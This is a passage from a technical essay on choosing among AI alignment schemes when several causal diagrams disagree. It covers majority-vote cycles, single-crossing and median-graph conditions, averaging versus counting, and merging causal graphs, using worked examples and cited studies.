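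In the example, T/I equals k, which rises steadily, so the cycle comes from the different starting values. If all three schemes start at 2 instead, each pair swaps only once: b and c at k = 1, a and b at k = 2, and a and c at k = 3.

Equal starting values are plausible if the schemes differ only in how they use feedback, and if feedback that shows no consequences is worthless to all of them. They are less plausible if one scheme also gives the system wider powers. Delay may have other drawbacks. Everitt and colleagues point out that testing a system's advice on climate change by following it could take a hundred years. But if these drawbacks lower every scheme's value by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change.

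With equal starting values, the majority stays consistent even if T/I rises and falls as the delay grows. The ranking depends on the delay only through T/I, so we can order the diagrams by T/I instead of k, and each pair still swaps at most once along that order. But the diagram with the median delay may then not give the majority's ranking. If influence first falls because judges recognise false claims, and later grows as the system changes their preferences, the modeller should solve the diagram with the median T/I.

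### Two parameters that vary freely

With one parameter, straight-line values ruled out cycles. They don't with two. Let s and t stand for two unrelated facts about the situation, and let the schemes have these invented values:

a = 3 − 2s − t, b = 2 + s − t, c = 1 + s + 2t.

| (s, t) | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 2 | 1 | abc |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 | bca |
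| (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | cab |

These are again the three rankings that form a cycle. Plotting s and t on a plane shows where they come from. Schemes a and b tie along the line s = 1/3, and b and c tie along the line t = 1/3. All three schemes are worth 2 where these lines meet, at (1/3, 1/3), so the line on which a and c tie also passes through that point. Together the three lines cut the plane into six wedges, one for each possible ranking of the schemes.

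This gives an exact test for three schemes whose values are linear in two parameters. Suppose the plausible values of s and t fill a convex region, so that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. If the three-way tie lies inside the region, all six rankings occur and some choice of weights produces a cycle. Otherwise, the region lies on one side of some line through the tie, so it touches at most four neighbouring wedges. The wedges form the same ring of rankings as before, and abc, bca and cab span five of them, so no choice of weights can produce a cycle. With more than three schemes, a modeller can repeat the test for every set of three.

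The delay example works the same way, with I and T as the two parameters. Its three schemes tie at I = 1 and T = 5/3. As the delay grows, the family follows a curve that bends around that point, from (0, 0) through (1, 1) to (2, 4). When the schemes share a starting value, they tie at (0, 0) instead, and the family cannot go around that point because I and T are never negative.

### Diagrams that lie between others

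Economists handle several parameters with a more general condition called intermediate preferences. One ranking lies between two others if it keeps every pairwise order those two share. For instance, acb lies between abc and cab because it puts a above b, the only order they share. A family has intermediate preferences if, whenever one diagram lies between two others, its ranking lies between theirs. For diagrams on a line, this is the same as single-crossing. With several parameters, we must first define when a diagram lies between two others.

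Under the definition in Grandmont's *Intermediate Preferences and the Majority Rule* (1978), a diagram lies between two others if it is on the line segment joining them. Linear values always satisfy his condition, because a gap that is positive at both ends of a segment is positive everywhere on it. The example with s and t therefore has intermediate preferences but still produces a cycle.

Grandmont's theorem further requires what *Majority relation and median representative ordering* (Demange, 2011) describes as a "total" median. In two dimensions, this is a point such that no line through it leaves more than half of the weight on one side. The majority ranking is then the ranking at that point. To see why for linear values, suppose the total median ranks x above y, and draw a line through it parallel to the line on which x and y tie. Every diagram on this new line, or on the side away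 from the tie line, also ranks x above y, and these diagrams hold at least half of the weight.

The three diagrams in the example have no total median, because any point we choose has some line through it that leaves two of them on one side. Suppose we add diagrams at (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1), both of which rank the schemes cba. The point (0.5, 0.5) is then a total median, because it is halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 1) and between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The majority ranking is cba, even though the three rankings that form the cycle are still present.

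But this depends on the weights. If new evidence moves the diagram at (1, 1) to (0, 0), the majority prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, each by 3 to 2. Demange notes that a total median rarely exists when there are several parameters, and that changing one voter typically brings the cycles back.

### Trees, grids and cubes

Demange's own theorem avoids this problem by placing the voters on a graph. A vertex now lies between two others if it is on a shortest path between them. If we join diagrams that differ in one parameter, the example becomes a path from (1, 0) through (0, 0) to (0, 1). The diagram at (0, 0) lies between the other two, but a ranks above c there and below c in both of the others. So the family does not have intermediate preferences on this graph.

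The theorem applies to median graphs, in which, for any three vertices, exactly one vertex lies on a shortest path between each pair of them. Trees, grids and cubes are median graphs. Demange proves that if preferences are intermediate on a median graph and an odd number of voters rank the options without ties, the majority ranking is the ranking at a single vertex. Clearwater, Puppe and Slinko (2015), in *Generalizing the Single-Crossing Property on Lines and Trees to Intermediate Preferences*, add that the rankings on the graph cannot produce a cycle, no matter how many voters hold each ranking.

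Trees suit the common case where a modeller has a baseline diagram and several variants that each change one assumption. Joining every variant to the baseline gives a star. Preferences are intermediate on this star if no two variants reverse the baseline's order of the same pair of schemes. In an example from Clearwater and colleagues, the centre of the star has the ranking abcd, and the other vertices have acbd, abdc and bacd. Each variant swaps a different pair, so the majority ranking is the baseline's unless one variant holds more than half of the weight. Clearwater and colleagues also prove that a star whose rankings all differ needs at least as many options as vertices, so a baseline with nine variants requires at least ten schemes.

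Each corner of a cube represents one set of answers to yes-or-no questions, and an edge joins corners that differ in one answer. Demange shows that if preferences are intermediate on a cube, the answer to a single question determines the order of any two options. Suppose again that schemes a and b use human judgement and c and d use automated checks. One question is which type is more reliable, another is whether a is better than b, and the third is whether c is better than d. Clearwater and colleagues use the eight resulting rankings as an example. As before, each question gets its own majority vote. Suppose three diagrams have the rankings abdc, bacd and cdab. Two place the human-judgement schemes first, two place a above b, and two place c above d, so the majority ranking is abcd, which none of the three diagrams has.

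The example with s and t fails because the order of a and c depends on both parameters. We can repair it by letting t raise the value of c by 0.5 instead of 2. The four corners of the square then have the rankings abc, bca, acb and cba. These are the four rankings from earlier in which a never comes second, so no weights on the corners can produce a cycle.

However, this works only if s and t really are yes-or-no facts. With the new numbers, all three schemes tie at (1/3, 2/3), inside the square. A diagram at (0.3, 0.9) has the ranking cab and forms a cycle with the diagrams at (0, 0) and (1, 0). A modeller who reduces a continuous quantity to "low" and "high" can therefore hide a cycle.

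*Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property* (Puppe and Slinko, 2015) proves a converse. If a set of rankings cannot produce a majority cycle, then adding every majority ranking that an odd number of voters from the set could have gives a set that forms a median graph. Two rankings in this graph share an edge when no other ranking in the set lies between them. The rankings abc, bca and cab cannot all belong to such a set, because a median graph would need a single ranking that lies between every two of them, and that ranking would have to put a above b, b above c and c above a.

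The graph need not match the modeller's original parameters. A family that fails on the obvious grid may still pass on another graph, and Clearwater and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds such a graph or shows that none exists.

### What mixtures require in several dimensions

Mixtures of schemes narrow the possibilities further. In *Convex Choice*, Kartik and Kleiner (2026) study preferences that depend on several parameters. They require that, for any menu, the parameter values at which a given option is best form a convex set. They show that this is almost the same as having a flat boundary between any two options (a line for two parameters, a plane for three), with the first option better on one side and the second on the other. The boundaries for different pairs can run in different directions, as they do for a, b and c in the example above.

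Under conditions that include smooth values and parameters that can take any real value, their results on mixtures leave only two kinds of family. Either the ranking depends on a single weighted sum of the parameters, or every option's value is linear in the parameters after a suitable rescaling within each diagram. For preferences that depend only on an option's distance from an ideal point, this essentially leaves squared distance, possibly with some directions weighted more than others.

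Kartik and Kleiner study individual choice and incentives, not majority voting, so the consequences for voting have to be derived separately. A family of the first kind effectively has one parameter. If only s + 2t matters, for example, we can order the diagrams by s + 2t. The ranking of any two schemes then changes at most once along that order, so the majority ranking is consistent.

A linear family that does not reduce to a weighted sum does not rule out cycles. It contains three schemes whose tie lines run in different directions, so the lines meet at a point, and diagrams placed around that point can produce a cycle. So only the families with effectively one parameter, among those Kartik and Kleiner's theorem allows, rule out cycles for every choice of diagrams and weights.

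The requirement that parameters can take any real value matters here. Kartik and Kleiner give an example with two positive parameters that fits neither description. Its ranking depends only on the ratio of the parameters, so for voting the family again has one parameter. The same is true of the delay family with equal starting values, since only T/I affects its ranking.

### When the schemes also vary in two ways

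The schemes have so far been a fixed list, but designers may be able to adjust a scheme in more than one respect. If schemes differ only in one setting, and each designer's value is strictly concave in that setting, majority preferences cannot cycle. This is no longer guaranteed when schemes differ in two settings.

In Richard McKelvey's 1976 model of majority voting, options are points in a space with two or more dimensions, and each voter prefers options closer to their own ideal point. McKelvey proved that, except in special cases, no option beats all the others, and a chain of majority votes leads from any option to any other. Norman Schofield extended the result in 1978 to smooth preferences in general. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller 2014) presents McKelvey's result alongside Charles Plott's theorem about the exceptions. The typical exception is a symmetric arrangement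 in which the ideal points pair off on opposite sides of a central one, like the five diagrams above.

Suppose designers choose what share of actions a human reviews and how many days pass before the human gives feedback. Three causal diagrams are equally plausible, and each implies a different ideal setting. Under each diagram, other settings rank lower the farther they are from its ideal, with ten percentage points counting as much as one day. The table gives squared distances, so lower numbers are better.

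| Setting | Diagram 1 (ideal: 30%, 2 days) | Diagram 2 (ideal: 90%, 2 days) | Diagram 3 (ideal: 30%, 8 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 4 days | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| 50%, 1 day | 5 | 17 | 53 |
| 10%, 2 days | 4 | 64 | 40 |
| 90%, 7 days | 61 | 25 | 37 |

Each setting ranks above the one listed before it in two of the three diagrams, but all three diagrams rank the last setting below the first. A team that keeps switching to the setting that most of its diagrams rank higher could therefore end up with a scheme that every diagram ranks below the one it started with.

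McKelvey's theorem assumes that every point in the space is available, so a short list of schemes may still have a winner. If the designers rule out reviewing only 10 percent of actions, the setting with 50 percent and one day beats both of the others.

Another option is to require more than a simple majority to switch schemes. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no option can defeat the mean voter's favourite by a 64 percent majority. The three diagrams here do not meet those conditions. The average of their ideal settings is 50 percent and four days, which loses to 50 percent and one day in two of the three diagrams (67 percent). Using the mean also gives up an advantage of the median on a line, which depends only on the order of the diagrams and not on the scale of each parameter.

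## What a majority over diagrams leaves out

A consistent majority ranking can still favour the wrong scheme. Counting diagrams ignores how much better one scheme is than another, and the result depends on which diagrams the modeller wrote down. Designers could instead average each scheme's value over the diagrams, act only where all the diagrams agree, or merge the diagrams into one and rank the schemes once.

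### Averages follow the mean and majorities the median

The earlier schemes whose reviewer may fail have values a = 10 − 12θ, b = 8 − 6θ and c = 5 − θ, where θ is the probability of failure. Suppose three of five equally weighted diagrams put θ at 0.1 and the other two put it at 0.9.

| Scheme | Value at θ = 0.1 (three diagrams) | Value at θ = 0.9 (two diagrams) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8.8 | −0.8 | 4.96 |
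| b | 7.4 | 2.6 | 5.48 |
| c | 4.9 | 4.1 | 4.58 |

Majority voting ranks the schemes abc, which is the ranking at the median θ of 0.1, while averaging each scheme's value over the diagrams ranks them bac. Each scheme's value is linear in θ, so its average equals its value at the mean θ of 0.42. Averaging therefore gives the ranking for the diagram at the mean θ, even if nobody thinks that diagram is plausible.

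The majority ranks scheme a first even though it does harm in two diagrams that together have 40 percent of the weight. The vote would be the same if a were worth −800 in both.

Mazaheri, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Omitted Labels Induce Nontransitive Paradoxes in Causality*, attribute Condorcet cycles mainly to this loss of information. A ranking abc doesn't record that the step from a to c is larger than the step from a to b. But they also show that numerical scores prevent cycles only if every comparison uses the same scale. Their example concerns medical studies that each look at two of three possible outcomes, but the same arithmetic applies to schemes. Suppose three diagrams value a, b and c at (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2). Each scheme averages 1, so they tie. If each pair is instead scored separately, by the share of the pair's combined value that each scheme provides, a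 gets 2/3, 0 and 1 against b. That averages 5/9, which is more than half, so a beats b. In the same way, b beats c and c beats a, each with an average of 5/9, which makes a cycle.

### Whether the diagrams share a scale

The usual defence of counting, given earlier, is that the diagrams may not share a unit of value. In the example, a leads b by 1.4 in each of three diagrams and trails by 3.4 in each of the two with θ = 0.9. If a unit of value in those two is worth less than about 0.62 of a unit in the others, the average ranks a first after all.

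This defence doesn't work for the review example, because all five diagrams assign the same value to the same outcome and θ changes only how likely the outcomes are. The defence is better when different people built the diagrams and scored the outcomes separately, or when the diagrams assign different values to the same outcome.

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, base an argument for averaging on a modest requirement. If one group of models prefers x to y, and a separate group either agrees or is indifferent, the combined group should prefer x to y. They prove that only a weighted average with a fixed weight for each model meets this requirement. The theorem needs a common scale, which they obtain by assuming that all the models agree on one comparison and setting its size to 1. For alignment schemes, that comparison might be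 between a task done safely and a task that ends in damage.

The theorem also requires that the models' outputs do not all lie on one line. In a family whose values are linear in θ, they do, and there the median meets the requirement too, apart from ties. The median of two combined groups lies between the medians of the separate groups. If x is better than y at both of those medians, it is better at every θ between them. So this argument doesn't favour averaging in the simplest families. It does once the diagrams differ in two or more independent ways. (The step about the median is a derivation.)

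With two diagrams, a majority vote picks the more plausible one. Kaptein (2025), in *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, criticises that practice using the example of a job-training programme. People who take the training are more likely to find work, perhaps because training helps or because people with good prospects sign up for it. If the first explanation has a probability of 60 percent, analysts commonly proceed as if it were certain. Suppose expanding the programme costs 10 and brings benefits of 15 if training helps and nothing otherwise. The majority favours expansion, but the expected benefit is only 9, which is less than the cost. If the probability were instead 40 percent and the benefit 30, the majority would reject expansion even though the expected benefit of 12 exceeds the cost.

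Kaptein finds that averaging over two causal structures is worth the effort when neither is close to certain, they imply substantially different effects, and the loss from a bad decision is sensitive to the size of the effect. All three conditions are likely to hold for a scheme that does well under one diagram and causes serious harm under another.

### Acting only where every diagram agrees

A more cautious rule ranks x above y only if every diagram does. The resulting ranking can't contain a cycle, because every diagram would then contain the same cycle. The rule needs no weights or common scale.

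In a linear family, the modeller has to compare two schemes only at the smallest and largest plausible θ. If the gap between the schemes is positive at both ends, it is positive everywhere in between. This shortcut fails for the repeated checks described earlier, where one check beats three at both ends of the range but loses in the middle.

The rule's drawback is that it leaves many pairs unranked. If θ lies between 0.1 and 0.4, the three review schemes a, b and c are worth 8.8, 7.4 and 4.9 at θ = 0.1, and 5.2, 5.6 and 4.6 at θ = 0.4. Both a and b beat c at each end, but a is ahead of b at 0.1 and behind it at 0.4, so the rule leaves a and b unranked. If θ lies between 0.1 and 0.9, the order is abc at one end and cba at the other, so the rule ranks no pair.

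Testing for agreement is hard when there are many possible diagrams. Padh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It*, let an expert list the arrows that must be present and those that must be absent. Their method then searches the remaining diagrams for the smallest and largest effects that fit the data, without going through every diagram. To compare two schemes, a modeller should bound the difference between their values, because separate bounds can overlap even when every diagram ranks the schemes the same way. Suppose scheme d is worth 7 − 6θ, exactly one less than b in every diagram. For θ between 0.1 and 0.9, b ranges from 2.6 to 7.4 and d from 1.6 to 6.4.

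When the diagrams disagree, designers need to know whether more data would help. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition*, study this for a known graph with hidden common causes. They call a decision unambiguous if every causal model that fits the data gives the effect the same sign. A finite sample is compatible with many underlying distributions, and each distribution allows a range of effects. These ranges can overlap. For example, if one distribution allows effects from −1 to 3 and another from −2 to 2, both allow everything from −1 to 2. If the values common to all the ranges include both positive and negative ones, then with high probability more observation will not settle the sign, and the designers would have to measure one of the hidden causes or run an experiment.

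Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, use disagreement between graphs to shorten the list of options instead. Their agent learns by trying interventions and observing the reward. It can't tell which of several graphs is correct, so it keeps the sets of variables that could be optimal to intervene on in at least one of them. This suits designers who will test the remaining schemes, but it is riskier when they must choose only once. In the five-diagram example, a is best at θ = 0.1 and c is best at θ = 0.9, so keeping only the schemes that are best in some listed diagram would discard b, which has the highest average.

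### Letting some diagrams disagree

Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, measured what happens when the causal graphs need not all agree. They studied people whom an automated system had turned down, for example for a mortgage, and looked for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. The data might not reveal whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving, so either graph could be right. In their illustration, the smallest change that works under each graph fails under the other, while a slightly larger change to both savings and debt works under both.

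Such a compromise may not exist. In an example Li and colleagues constructed with 20 possible graphs, all 100 applicants had a change that worked in the first 15 graphs, but only 38 had one that worked in the first 18, and none had one that worked in all 20. When a change had to work in only 80 percent of the graphs, 95 applicants had one. Because the graphs were ordered to make agreement disappear gradually, these numbers are possible but not necessarily typical.

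They also ran simulations in which they knew the true graph. In the largest, a chain of 20 variables, their method recommended changes for 341 of 1,000 people when each change had to work in every graph, and 251 of these changes actually worked. Requiring a change to work in only 80 percent of the graphs raised the number of recommendations to 436 but lowered the number that worked to 184. Under the relaxed rule, a change could fail in four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph could be one of them. Similarly, a majority of diagrams can rank alignment schemes wrongly, even by a wide margin, if the correct diagram is in the minority.

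Averaging over graphs can do much worse than counting them when it averages the wrong quantity. In one comparison, with three variables and known mechanisms, about 84 percent of the recommended changes worked when the rule counted graphs. When the rule required only that the system's average score reach the approval threshold, 4 percent worked, because a high score in one graph could make up for rejections in others. With 20 variables, the two rules did about equally badly, at 32 percent. Applicants care about approval, not the score. If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the average over graphs is the share of graphs in which the change works. The three-variable result is therefore a reason to define the designers' value carefully rather than to prefer votes.

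### Merging the diagrams first

The remaining option is to merge the diagrams into one and rank the schemes in it. The ranking is then bound to be consistent, but the merged diagram may not be valid. In *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014) imagine three experts on famine. One thinks crop yields affect famine, which affects political conflict. Another thinks famine affects conflict, which affects crop yields. The third thinks conflict affects crop yields, which affect famine. If they vote on each arrow, all three arrows pass by two votes to one and form a loop, which a valid causal diagram can't contain.

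Keeping every arrow that any expert draws can also create loops. Keeping only the arrows that all the experts draw avoids loops but may leave almost no arrows. Bradley and colleagues prove that, with three or more variables, no method can simultaneously accept every possible set of loop-free graphs, always return a loop-free graph, decide each arrow separately while treating its presence and absence evenly, and avoid making one expert a dictator.

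A higher threshold can prevent loops. With m variables, loops are impossible if each arrow needs the support of more than (m − 1)/m of the experts, because at least one expert would have to have drawn every arrow in the loop. The same argument works for rankings. Cycles are impossible among three schemes if every win requires more than two-thirds of the weight, and among ten schemes if it requires more than 90 percent. Designers can therefore choose a rule between a simple majority and full agreement, though it too leaves pairs unranked.

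Loops are also impossible if everyone agrees on the order of events and draws arrows only from earlier events to later ones. Many of the alignment diagrams described above are laid out in time steps, so they meet this condition.

Bradley and colleagues describe another safe case that closely resembles single-crossing. Suppose the experts can be lined up so that, for each arrow, those who draw it are all on one side of those who don't. The majority's graph is then the median expert's graph. A family in which arrows can appear but never disappear as θ grows meets this condition.

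But that diagram's ranking can differ from the majority's. In the earlier example with three planning horizons, only scheme a is unsafe in the median diagram, so the merged diagram ranks b first, c second and a last when performance decides ties. Yet most of the diagrams rank a above b, and the pairwise vote produces a cycle. Designers who looked only at the merged diagram would miss the cycle.

Averaging joint probabilities across diagrams can also make two events dependent when every diagram treats them as independent. Suppose two equally plausible diagrams agree that a reviewer's failure and a system's misbehaviour are independent. One gives each event a probability of 0.1, and the other gives each 0.5. The probability that both happen is 0.01 in the first diagram and 0.25 in the second, which averages to 0.13. But each event has an average probability of 0.3, so if they were independent,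 both would happen with probability 0.09. Bradley and colleagues recommend settling the arrows first and then averaging the probabilities for each variable separately, which keeps the independence and gives 0.09.

For choosing a scheme, 0.13 is the better figure. The designers don't know which diagram is right, and a failed review would be evidence for the one in which misbehaviour is also common. The two events are therefore correlated as far as the designers can tell, even though neither causes the other. The difference can change the decision. If a scheme gains 10 but loses 100 when both events occur, its expected value is 1 with the merged probabilities and −3 with the average over diagrams. (If the diagrams differ only in one number in one table, using the mean of that number gives the same ranking as averaging the values.)

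Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, merge causal models only when they are compatible. Under their strictest definition, for every variable that two models share, one model must contain all the causal information in the other, perhaps in more detail. Two diagrams with the same variables fail this test if they disagree about a single arrow. Friedenberg and Halpern (2020), in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, extend the approach to experts who disagree because they focus on different parts of a problem. That could help a team in which one person models the training process and another models the human overseers. When models remain incompatible, Alrajeh and colleagues assign probabilities based on how reliable the experts are, then average to get the probability that each intervention works.

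### Diagrams are not citizens

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Majority voting on restricted domains*, provide perhaps the best general case for majority voting. They prove that, on a large class of domains, it is the only method that can always give consistent results, treat all voters alike, and not favour accepting a statement over rejecting it. So if the diagrams in a family never produce a cycle and deserve equal treatment, there is little reason to look for another voting method.

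People deserve equal treatment because each of them has a stake in the result. A diagram has no stake, and the number of diagrams depends on how finely the modeller divided up the possibilities. This makes the majority ranking easy to shift, as the review schemes show when a modeller adds near-copies of the diagrams at either end:

| Values of θ | Median θ | Majority ranking | Mean θ | Ranking by average |
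|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.40 | bac | 0.40 | bac |
| The same, plus 0.11 and 0.12 | 0.20 | abc | 0.32 | abc |
| The same five, plus 0.76, 0.77, 0.78 and 0.79 | 0.76 | cba | 0.57 | bca |

All three lists are single-crossing and have a consistent majority ranking, but each has a different winner, even though nobody has learned anything new about the reviewer. Adding copies can also change the winner under equal-weight averaging, though here it takes more copies to make c win. The copies don't affect the rule that requires full agreement, because they lie inside the original range.

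*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) studies how to weight a collection that may contain near-duplicates, such as the tasks in a benchmark. It proposes that similar items share weight, so that adding copies of an item doesn't increase its influence. A simple rule of this kind gives each diagram a weight equal to the length of the part of the scale from 0 to 1 that lies closer to it than to any other diagram. Under this rule, all three lists in the table have a weighted median of 0.5 and the majority ranking bca.

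Sharing weight between similar diagrams removes the median's independence of scale, because the weights depend on the distances between diagrams, and those distances depend on the scale of θ. If the modeller applies the same rule to θ² instead, the weighted median of the original five diagrams moves to θ = 0.8, and c wins rather than b.

The remedy also conflicts with Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi's argument for averaging. In their theorem, a model's weight doesn't depend on which other models are present. They also show that similar models must have similar weights if small changes to a model have only small effects on the result. A model and its near-copy together therefore have about twice the influence of the original alone. Designers who want copies to share weight must give up the requirement that led to fixed weights.

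### What the weights must represent

Both problems are easier to handle if a diagram's weight is the probability that it describes the real situation, exactly or closely. Splitting a diagram into two near-copies then splits its probability between them, so the median and the mean change little. A change of scale makes no difference either, because the probability that θ lies between 0.1 and 0.2 equals the probability that θ² lies between 0.01 and 0.04.

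Probabilities for the graphs are hard to obtain because observations often can't single out one graph. Li and colleagues used equal weights where they had no reason to prefer one graph, and suggest estimating weights from how often each graph appears when an analyst repeats the search on resampled data. Kaptein's simulations indicate that, for two variables, existing search methods can supply usable probabilities within limits and under strong assumptions about how the data arise. For an AI system that nobody has built yet, there may be no data to search, in which case the weights will have to come from expert judgement.

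Weighting causal graphs incorrectly can give worse results than weighting them equally. Li and colleagues tested this on 500 simulated people, recommending a change only if it worked in graphs holding 80 percent of the total weight. With equal weights, they recommended 205 changes, of which 162 worked. When they put 80 percent of the weight on an incorrect graph that made changes look too effective, they recommended 258, of which only 38 worked. With the same weight on the correct graph, all 236 recommendations worked. They chose the incorrect graph to mislead, so this was a stress test and not an estimate of the usual damage.

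Once the weights are probabilities, designers who share a scale of value can also compute averages, which narrows the case for counting. Counting still needs less information, though. To know that a beats b by majority in the review example, designers need only judge that θ is more likely than not to be below 1/3. Suppose they put that probability at 60 percent and can say nothing more about θ. Its mean could then be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.60, so they can't tell whether a or b has the higher average.

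## How often observed rankings meet the conditions

A modeller who cannot prove that a family of diagrams rules out cycles can still solve some of the diagrams and test the resulting rankings. Researchers have run such tests on rankings of language models and on people's preferences. Nobody appears to have published a collection of rankings of alignment schemes, so the rates below come from other fields and apply only partly to diagrams.

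### Testing a list of rankings

Suppose three diagrams rank five schemes edbca, edcba and decab, an example that Elkind and colleagues use for voters. To test for single-peakedness, their method builds the line of schemes from the outside in. Any scheme that some diagram ranks last must go at an end of the line. Diagrams 1 and 2 rank a last and diagram 3 ranks b last, so a and b go at the two ends. If some diagram ranked a third scheme last, the test would fail, because a line has only two ends.

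Every diagram ranks c lowest among the remaining schemes, so c goes next to a or next to b. Diagram 1 ranks both e and b above c, so placing c next to b would create a dip between e and b. Scheme c therefore goes next to a. The last two schemes, d and e, fit in either order, which gives the lines a, c, d, e, b and a, c, e, d, b. For m schemes and n diagrams, the number of steps grows in proportion to mn, about as many as it takes to read the rankings.

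To test for single-crossing, the modeller counts the pairs of schemes on which two diagrams disagree. If no pair swaps back, these counts add up along the order. Diagrams 1 and 2 disagree on one pair (b and c), diagrams 2 and 3 on two (d and e, a and b), and diagrams 1 and 3 on three. Since 1 + 2 = 3, the profile is single-crossing in this order. The rankings abc, bca and cab are not single-crossing in any order, because any two of them disagree on two pairs and the sum would have to be four. With more diagrams, the modeller repeats this check for the first diagram with each later pair of neighbours.

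This version suits a family indexed by θ because θ already puts the diagrams in order, and the shortcut of solving only the median θ depends on that order. If the check fails, another algorithm in the survey searches for a different order that works. Both algorithms take a number of steps proportional to nm log m.

A third approach is to search for small patterns that a condition forbids. Single-peakedness forbids two kinds of pattern. In the first, each of three schemes is ranked last among the three by some diagram. In the second, one diagram ranks a and d above b and b above c, while another ranks c and d above b and b above a. Value restriction forbids only the cyclic trio, and single-crossing forbids 30 patterns, not counting those that differ only in the names of the schemes or the order of the diagrams. The advantage is that a failed test points to a few diagrams and schemes, which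 the modeller can check for mistakes.

### What a sample of θ can miss

If a family is single-peaked, single-crossing or value-restricted, so is every sample from it. A sample that fails one of these conditions therefore proves that the whole family fails it, while a sample that passes is much weaker evidence because the whole family may still fail.

For example, suppose a modeller uses ten diagrams to rank the earlier schemes with one check (a), three checks (b) and advice only (c). The probability x that a check misses an error is 0.05 in the first diagram, 0.15 in the second, and so on up to 0.95. The first four diagrams give the ranking abc, the next two bac, the one at 0.65 cba, and the last three cab. Scheme c never comes second, so this sample is value-restricted. But it has no diagram with x between 0.60 and about 0.64, the narrow range that gives the ranking bca and made the earlier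 cycle possible.

Between 0.55 and 0.65, the sampled ranking goes from bac to cba, which takes two swaps. When the values change smoothly and no three curves meet at one point, schemes swap one pair at a time, so the sample must have skipped at least one ranking. A modeller should add diagrams between any two neighbours whose rankings disagree on more than one pair.

This still won't catch everything, since two curves can cross and cross back between samples. Diagrams at 0.35 and 0.75 both rank a above b, although b is ahead for most of the range between them. If V has a formula, it is safer to solve for the points where the curves cross. If V jumps at a threshold, the modeller needs to locate the thresholds too, because a jump can reverse several pairs at once. (These steps are derivations. The survey's algorithms take the full list of rankings as given.)

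### How often random rankings pass

Passing a test means little if random rankings would usually pass it too. In *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, Lackner and Lackner (2015) calculated how often independent, uniformly random rankings are single-peaked on some line. The first row of the table comes from Gordienko and colleagues, and the others from Lackner and Lackner.

| Number of rankings | Number of options | Chance of being single-peaked |
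|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 78% |
| 5 | 3 | 38% |
| 10 | 3 | 5% |
| 5 | 4 | 5% |
| 5 | 5 | Below 0.3% |

Three diagrams that rank three schemes in a single-peaked way are hardly evidence of structure, but five diagrams would be very unlikely to rank five schemes that way if their rankings were independent.

Neighbouring diagrams in a family mostly agree, and identical rankings are trivially single-peaked. Lackner and Lackner examine the Mallows model, in which rankings scatter around a central one, and each additional pair of options that a ranking orders differently from the central one multiplies its probability by a number φ. At φ = 0.05, ten rankings of five options are single-peaked at least 86 percent of the time. At φ = 0.3, this lower bound is only 2 percent. Estimates of φ from real data range from 0.7 to almost 1.

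Neither model describes a one-parameter family well. In a single-crossing family, the ranking may change from abcde to its exact reverse as θ grows. The diagrams at the two ends then give opposite orders for every pair, yet the majority ranking is consistent. These calculations don't include a fair baseline for diagrams, which would start from random curves V(x, θ) instead of random rankings.

In random baselines, a consistent majority is much more common than single-peakedness. Suppose that every way of dividing the voters among the six rankings of three options is equally likely. With five voters, Lackner and Lackner's formulas imply a 60 percent chance of a single-peaked profile and a 95 percent chance of a consistent majority. With 25 voters, the figures are 7 and 94 percent. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a single-peaked profile approaches zero, while the chance of a consistent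 majority approaches 15 in 16. This assumption is perhaps the most relevant random baseline for a modeller who thinks all six rankings are possible and has no idea how to weight them.

### Metrics that rank language models

Gordienko and colleagues ran the tests on real rankings from HELM, a public framework for evaluating language models. The rankings cover the 57 subjects of the MMLU test, the same subjects as the cycles described earlier. The researchers formed 83 sets of three to nine models, 23 chosen by hand and 60 at random. The voters were six metrics, which they combined into 42 sets of three to six. Four of the metrics measure accuracy and differ only in how strictly they match the model's answer to the correct one. The other two measure speed and brevity.

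This gives 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, or 198,702 profiles when each subject counts separately. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65 percent of the profiles, compared with 66.64 percent for random rankings of the same sizes. The gap widens with the number of models. With three metrics, the figures are 98.3 percent for real rankings and 94.4 percent for random ones when there are three models, and 80.0 and 14.2 percent when there are nine.

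Single-peakedness held on all 57 subjects in 40.9 percent of the combinations when the researchers broke ties alphabetically, which puts two tied models in the same order under every metric. When they broke ties at random, the figure fell to 30.3 percent.

Much of the consistency comes from metrics that measure nearly the same thing, as the results for sets of three metrics show:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Consistent majority |
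|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 99.98% | 100.00% |
| Two accuracy metrics, one of speed or brevity | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy metric, speed and brevity | 39.79% | 80.84% |

In the middle row, the two accuracy metrics usually agree and outvote the third. Only the last row has three metrics that measure different things, and its rankings look no more orderly than random ones. Among random profiles with the same numbers of models and metrics, 46 percent are single-peaked, compared with 39.79 percent of the observed profiles. A rough calculation from the sizes of the 83 model sets suggests that 79 to 85 percent of random profiles have a consistent majority, compared with 80.84 percent of the observed profiles.

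In the same way, near-copies of one diagram can make a family look consistent simply by outvoting the rest.

### Consistent rankings that fail the stricter tests

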